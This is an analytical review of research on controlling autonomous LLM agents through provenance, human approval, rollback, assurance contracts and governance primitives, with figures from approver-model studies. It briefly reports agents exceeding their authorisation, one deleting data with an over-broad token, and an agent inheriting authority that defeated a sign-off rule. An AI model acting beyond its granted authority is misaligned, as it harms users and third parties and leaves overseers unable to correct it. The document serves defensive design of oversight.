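The claim that prevention will sometimes fail is the safest of the four. If a task succeeds only when every step does, and each step independently has a 99% chance of success, a 69-step task is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang et al.) extends this calculation to errors that an agent can still correct. It assumes that an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and that an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming an irreversible failure. If errors are never corrected, about one run in ten gets through 100 steps without such a failure. If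 each step has a 25% chance of correcting an existing error, about six in ten do. The percentages are invented, but they show how much correction can matter even when the agent makes mistakes at the same rate.

*Parallax* (2026), a design for controlling agents, applies similar reasoning to attacks. Three of its four principles are meant to block harmful actions before they run. The fourth is to save enough of the system's state for a rollback, because a new kind of attack or an ambiguous action may pass all the checks.

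Whether people can watch every step depends on how many steps there are and how much their attention costs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that more agents can produce more code, but the time people have for review stays the same. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a model in which computing power and accumulated knowledge make automation cheaper, while checking becomes more expensive because experts are scarce and the results of the work take longer to appear. The paper predicts that companies will respond by deploying agents they have not verified rather than slowing down.

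That prediction is theoretical, and practice so far is more mixed. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Many deployers evidently keep runs short enough for people to check. The premise applies fully only to deployers who want agents to work for longer.

The claim about tracing is too strong. PocketOS got its data back without anyone first establishing why the agent had used the token, and a contract can make a deployer pay for damage regardless of what the trace contains. But suppose an agent updates 500 orders and gets 12 of them wrong. Restoring the whole database would also undo the 488 correct updates, so the shop needs to know which 12 to repair. It also needs the trace to learn whether the fault lay with the agent, a stored policy or the person who approved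 the work. Without provenance, people can often repair harm only by restoring everything, and they may have to assign responsibility by a general rule instead of the facts.

The conclusion also depends on the value judgement that nobody should put other people's money, data or bookings at risk without being able to answer for the damage and correct it. A programmer who runs an agent on a spare computer may reasonably accept the loss of a few files, but the car rental firms that relied on PocketOS had no such choice. The argument is therefore strongest when the agent's mistakes harm people who did not choose to use it.

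### How each requirement depends on the others

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts incidents by how an agent failed its user. It treats limiting an agent beforehand, stopping it during a task and reversing its actions afterwards as the same ability used at different times. In two of its incidents, an agent went beyond what it was authorized to do, and the provider responded by reducing what the product could do for everyone because it had no intermediate control between letting the agent operate fully and not letting it operate at all.

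Rollback depends on provenance, and Ding and colleagues state this dependence most precisely. They propose five invariants, or rules that should hold however an agent's stored information changes. The examples below use the shop's support agent.

| Invariant | What it requires | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Authority monotonicity | Stored information can influence an action only under a current permission, which may narrow but never silently widen | A manager lowers the refund limit to €50, but the agent keeps using the old limit of €100 |
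| Scope non-expansion | Information stays with the users, tasks and period it was meant for | The agent leaves a parcel with a neighbour because a different customer once asked for that |
| Provenance preservation | A summary keeps enough about its sources for people to check and revise it | The agent's notes contain a refund rule but no longer show where it came from |
| Deletion propagation | Deleting an item also removes its copies and anything derived from it | The shop deletes a customer's address, but an older summary still contains it |
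| Rollback traceability | Every action has a link to the records that justified it | The shop discovers that a stored policy is wrong but cannot find the refunds that relied on it |

To meet the last invariant, the harness has to save the link when the agent acts. Suppose the shop later finds that its agent stored a refund period of 90 days instead of 30. The shop can follow the links to every refund that relied on the error and decide which ones to recover. If the harness saved no links, someone has to reconstruct them from the log, which is much less reliable.

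Ding and colleagues call provenance the precondition for the rest of this work, because people cannot remove or reverse a record's consequences without knowing what they are. They also say that an agent that wipes its memory after each task satisfies the invariants automatically. That claim is too broad for rollback traceability, since wiping memory does not reverse a payment.

Oversight depends on evidence too. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a language model decided whether to allow a coding agent's commands. When it saw only the command, 44.1% of the dangerous cases ended in harm, and it wrongly blocked 52.0% of their harmless counterparts. When it also saw the full conversation, harm fell to 17.6%, but wrongful blocks rose to 61.8%. When it saw the command and evidence of its effects, gathered before they became permanent, harm fell to 1.0% and it wrongly blocked nothing. The approver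 was a model, so people may benefit less. Still, the result is a good reason to show reviewers what an action would change instead of a longer transcript.

A reliable undo, in turn, makes some approvals unnecessary. *GoEX* (2024), an early design for running agents, proposed that people judge the results of actions afterwards, if they could undo an action or limit its damage. For example, the software could copy an email before deleting it. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent whose developers label each kind of action as never, always or possibly irreversible. The agent can scroll a page without approval, but the user must approve a file upload. For actions that might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model determines whether approval is needed.

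Undo is a poor replacement for approval if the agent has to notice the mistake. *Shall We Approve?* compares two systems that observe changes to files. Caper has a judge outside the agent examine a command's effects before they become permanent. YoloFS shows the agent the changes after the command has run and leaves it to undo them. With YoloFS, the agent undid changes in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. It safely completed 22.5% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 60.8% with Caper. In another comparison, YoloFS left slightly more harm than having no approval at all, 21.2% compared with 19.7%, because nobody can recall a password or token once the agent has sent it.

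Rollback also needs someone to work out what went wrong. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In 31% of the runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. The agents usually changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief.

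### The assurance contract

Bilal and colleagues combine these dependencies in an assurance contract for agents that run networks and IT systems. For each level of autonomy *k*, which they call a rung, the contract has five terms:

C_k = (T_k, R_k, G_k, U_k, B_k)

- **T_k** is the set of tools the agent may use. It separates tools that read information, tools that propose changes and tools that carry them out.
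- **R_k** is the evidence the agent must collect before it reaches a conclusion or acts.
- **G_k** is the set of gates that the agent cannot bypass, including any human approval.
- **U_k** covers staged release, rollback and audit.
- **B_k** sets budgets for the cost of tool calls, time, uncertainty and risk.

The first of the four rungs is a copilot, which finds and summarises information. The second, an analyst, also runs diagnostic queries and tests competing explanations of a fault. The third, a planner–executor, drafts changes and carries out a limited set of them. The fourth, a closed-loop controller, continuously detects and repairs faults within a narrow range of permitted actions.

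Suppose a web service becomes slow after a routine update. The contract asks much less of a copilot that helps an engineer investigate than of a planner–executor that may change the service's configuration:

| Term | Copilot, read-only | Planner–executor, may change the configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Search logs and recent changes, summarise them, suggest queries | The same, plus draft a change, such as switching off a new feature, and apply changes of approved kinds |
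| Evidence | Observations with their sources and, where available, their times | The trace, the exact change, its preconditions, an estimate of the risk and evidence that rollback is possible |
| Gates | Hide sensitive data, require citations, limit the rate of requests | Check the change against policies and safety rules, and obtain any required approval |
| Release, rollback and audit | Keep the trace and the summary | Release in stages, have a rollback plan, sign the record of the change and watch the service afterwards |
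| Budgets and success | Few tool calls; relevant evidence found faster, with few false citations | Limited time and risk; no broken safety rule among those checked, and a quick rollback if the service gets worse |

A run satisfies the contract only if it meets every term. A run with a complete trace still fails if it has no rollback plan, as does a run that makes a successful repair but skips a gate. The contract requires checks, rollback and audit as soon as the agent has even one tool that can carry out a change. It puts the prerequisite argument in a form that software could partly enforce.

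Bilal and colleagues present the contract as a template for design and reporting, and nobody has shown that following it reduces harm. None of the 13 working systems in their survey was a closed-loop controller, and no evaluation ran through to rollback.

The contract also leaves the hardest choices to the deployer: what evidence is enough and how much risk to allow. Bilal and colleagues warn that the model should not supply the risk limit. The deployer has to use an independent check to estimate how often actions break the rules across a stated range of incidents. Even a sound gate covers only the rules and conditions described to it. A configuration can pass every check and still cause an outage because the network information was out of date.

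### Following one action from permission to complaint

Shi and DiFranzo follow a single consequential action through seven stages, instead of listing what a whole system must have. Imagine that an airline's agent cancels a booking for two travellers because one of them asked it to:

1. **Permission:** Who authorised the cancellation, and could that person decide for both travellers?
2. **Action:** Which tool call cancelled the booking, and which tickets did it affect?
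3. **Trace:** What evidence connects the request and the airline's policy to the cancellation?
4. **Approval point:** Who could have stopped the agent before it cancelled the tickets?
5. **Validation:** What checked the cancellation against the airline's own records, independently of the agent, and could it have blocked the action?
6. **Recovery:** Can the airline restore the seats or pay compensation, and how long does it have?
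7. **Contestation:** How can the second traveller, who never used the agent, challenge the decision, and who will review it?

This test is useful because a list of features can hide gaps between them. A company may have logs, approval points and rollback, but its approval points may cover refunds and not cancellations. Its log may record a cancellation without the version of the policy that allowed it. Shi and DiFranzo do not want seven prompts for every action, and they accept that low-risk reading may need no approval.

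Contestation goes beyond the usual accounts of the three requirements, but it depends on all of them. The second traveller needs provenance to identify the decision, a person with the authority to review it, and some way to restore the ticket or offset its loss. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also asks whether a user can contest a completed action and whether the record contains enough provenance to settle the dispute.

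Shi and DiFranzo warn that observation can become a substitute for accountability. An agent saves people time because they no longer check each step, so they rely more on the surrounding system to stop and correct the agent. If that system only records what happened, users must again check the agent's work themselves, often when it is too late to change anything. A company can answer criticism by recording more, without giving anyone new power to intervene.

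This conclusion rests on public documents, so it does not show how often companies make the substitution. The danger is real, though. OpenAI's records let METR reconstruct much of the attack on Hugging Face but did not prevent it. A deployer with only a detailed trace has therefore met at most one of the three requirements.

### Where all three are too much to ask

An agent that can only read has no outside changes to reverse. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a scientific query, which may have little need for rollback. Bilal and colleagues assign their copilot no rollback duty. Such an agent still needs provenance, because people act on its answers. If the copilot blames the wrong part of the slow service, an engineer may restart that part and make the problem worse. The engineer can avoid this by checking the logs it cites.

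A deployer also has to be sure the agent really is read-only. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, most deployments cannot yet satisfactorily answer the question of whether any two tools that are acceptable separately could together disclose more than the task requires.

Irreversible actions are a more serious problem for the argument. If every action had to be reversible, agents could not send email, and the same rule would stop employees from sending it too. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* points out that reversibility depends on which operations the deployer permits, and that adding an undo button later cannot make an irreversible operation reversible.

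Wang and colleagues recommend staging where possible, which means holding back outgoing effects, such as an email in an outbox, until something has checked them. *Parallax* calls for human approval of irreversible actions that affect outside systems. Shi and DiFranzo want more evidence and more independent review as an action becomes harder to repair.

These measures reduce the risk but do not fully replace rollback, because reviewers miss many errors. The deployer should therefore limit the possible loss as well, for example with a spending limit or a list of permitted recipients. The defensible requirement is that the deployer can bear and answer for any loss that remains after repair. On this reading, rollback is a prerequisite for letting an agent take consequential actions without approval, but not for every use of agents.

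### When oversight costs more than the agent saves

*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) gives a formula for the number of staff hours an agent must save on each job to be worth using:

h* = (C/N + c) / r

*C* is the extra fixed cost of the agent, *N* is the number of jobs, *c* is the extra cost per job apart from labour, and *r* is the cost of an hour of staff time. If the extra fixed cost is $100,000, the extra cost per job is $100 and staff cost $150 an hour, the agent has to save more than 67 hours per job for 10 jobs, 34 hours for 20, or 14 hours for 50. These are net savings, after subtracting the time people spend on checking, rework and cases that the agent passes to them.

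An agent's accuracy is a poor predictor of how much human review it will need. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's.

If the checks cost more than the agent saves, the deployer can choose a different task, reduce the agent's autonomy or make checking cheaper. Leaving out the checks may look profitable only because customers and other third parties bear the losses. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* sets the goal of making work easier to check than to accept uncritically. On its author's website, an agent submits every change in a fixed format that shows exactly what is different, and it cannot publish a page or write to the live database. The format makes a change easy to inspect, but the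 author acknowledges that it is not evidence that the change is correct.

The objection is stronger when going without the agent also harms people. If an agent could end a hospital's computer outage an hour sooner, waiting for a perfect rollback system could harm patients. The hospital should compare that harm with the harm the agent might do. It could let the agent restart failed components now and keep changes to patient records under human control.

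### Whether identity and least privilege come first

Another objection accepts the three requirements but holds that organisations should begin with something more basic. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, propose five components of control, each of which answers a question:

- **Discovery:** Does the organisation know that the agent exists?
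- **Identity:** Can it establish which agent is acting?
- **Governance:** May the agent take this action?
- **Attestation:** Can an outsider verify the record of what happened?
- **Supply chain:** What is the agent made of, and has any of it changed?

They argue that none of the five controls can replace another. An unknown agent will not ask for permission or write to the official log, so the other controls cover only the agents that take part. A workload that holds a valid credential but appears in no known code is a warning sign that a list of registered agents would miss. Supply chain controls matter because someone could alter a tool description that the agent reads. The agent might then behave differently while its identity, permissions and log all looked normal.

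Oswal and Cadeddu are right about the order, because an organisation cannot trace or stop an agent it does not know about. But much of their list already falls under the three requirements. Identity, attestation and supply chain are parts of provenance, and their governance component includes a form of human oversight, a switch that people can use to stop a running agent. Their list omits rollback, but this does not contradict their argument, because they claim that all five components are necessary, not that they are sufficient.

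Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, also belongs near the beginning. A narrower token would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, and preventing a deletion is better than recovering from one, however quickly. But an agent that is allowed to issue refunds can still send one to the wrong customer. Permissions can also fail when an agent acts with a person's authority. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes how a rule at Amazon Web Services requiring two people to sign off gave no protection, because the agent had inherited the authority that was supposed to enforce it.

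The architecture also has drawbacks. Every action waits for a decision, each agent needs extra software beside it, and an outage of the control system stops every agent it governs. Oswal and Cadeddu say that simpler checks inside the agent's program are enough if the agent's actions are few and fixed, it works in one trusted environment, and no outsider will ever need proof of what it did. This supports matching controls to an agent's authority instead of requiring the same set everywhere.

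They work for Aurite AI, which develops such a system, and they report no measured outcomes. The system runs in a few private pilots. It does not yet search for unknown agents or check an agent's components before allowing an action.

### Evidence that the controls work

While building their system, Oswal and Cadeddu found that a component meant to verify records had verified none for fifty days, even though its status was "ready". A deployer should therefore ask for more than a list of controls or a "ready" status.

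*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* recommends using simulated attacks and deliberate faults to test permissions, separate approvals and recovery. Watching compliant agents cannot show whether the controls would stop one that broke the rules. For errors that rules cannot block, such as unsupported claims, the number of tests matters, because finding no errors in 12 independent cases is still compatible with a failure rate of about 22%.

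Tests with deliberate faults are especially informative about rollback. A deployer that tests only runs without faults would miss both the duplicate effects that retries can cause and the value of preventing them. Wang and colleagues cite the benchmark UndoBench, in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated an external effect in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, LIMBO, attaching a unique identifier to every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%.

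Controls also have to fit together. Wang and colleagues express this as a condition:

Γ ∧ Gᵢ ⊨ Aᵢ₊₁

Here Gᵢ is what one control guarantees, Aᵢ₊₁ is what the next control assumes, and Γ is the set of assumptions about the environment. The condition means that the guarantee and these assumptions together must imply what the next control assumes. If tests pass for version 7 of a program and the release tool publishes version 8, both controls may have worked correctly, but nobody has tested the published program. The same gap exists if a manager approves a refund of €80 and the payment tool sends €800. Tying the test result to the exact version and the approval to the exact amount closes these gaps.

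The table below arranges Wang and colleagues' guidance by requirement. Its first row, on inventory and access, is based on Oswal and Cadeddu. Wang and colleagues did not test these controls. In 92 of the runs they studied, the agents changed no shared or outside system, so the advice on irreversible effects rests on other research.

| Requirement | When the agent ... | Engineering control | Evidence a deployer should demand |
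|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and access | Is one of many in the organisation | A search for unknown agents, verified identities and narrow permissions | A list of agents and credentials that appear in one source but not another; tests in which the system refuses forbidden calls |
| Provenance | Keeps or shares information for a long time | A record of where each item came from and what has used it; a way to withdraw bad items | How often a withdrawal reaches everything that relied on the item, and whether later decisions are still sound |
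| Provenance | Reads untrusted content | Separation between information and the authority to act; fixed rules for tool use; a known origin for each tool | How often attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, under the same permissions |
| Provenance and oversight | Works with other agents | Enforced ownership of shared work, handovers with version numbers and a limit on how long the agents can continue | Performance when several agents rely on the same faulty source, with the same budget |
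| Oversight | Needs human approval | A review bundle that shows effects and evidence; a review policy set for a stated reliability target | Reviewers' workload and the errors that remain at that target |
| Oversight | Relies on a model to judge its work | Evidence that the agent did not supply; tests with planted violations | How often the judge accepts the agent's actual errors |
| Oversight | Runs for hours or over several sessions | Regular comparison of the agent's record of its task with the real system | How often it succeeds in every one of several repeated trials, and how long errors go unnoticed |
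| Rollback | Causes irreversible effects | Staging, a log of effects that survives a restore, and identifiers that let the receiving service reject duplicates | Rates of duplicate actions and unrepaired harm after deliberate timeouts and restores |
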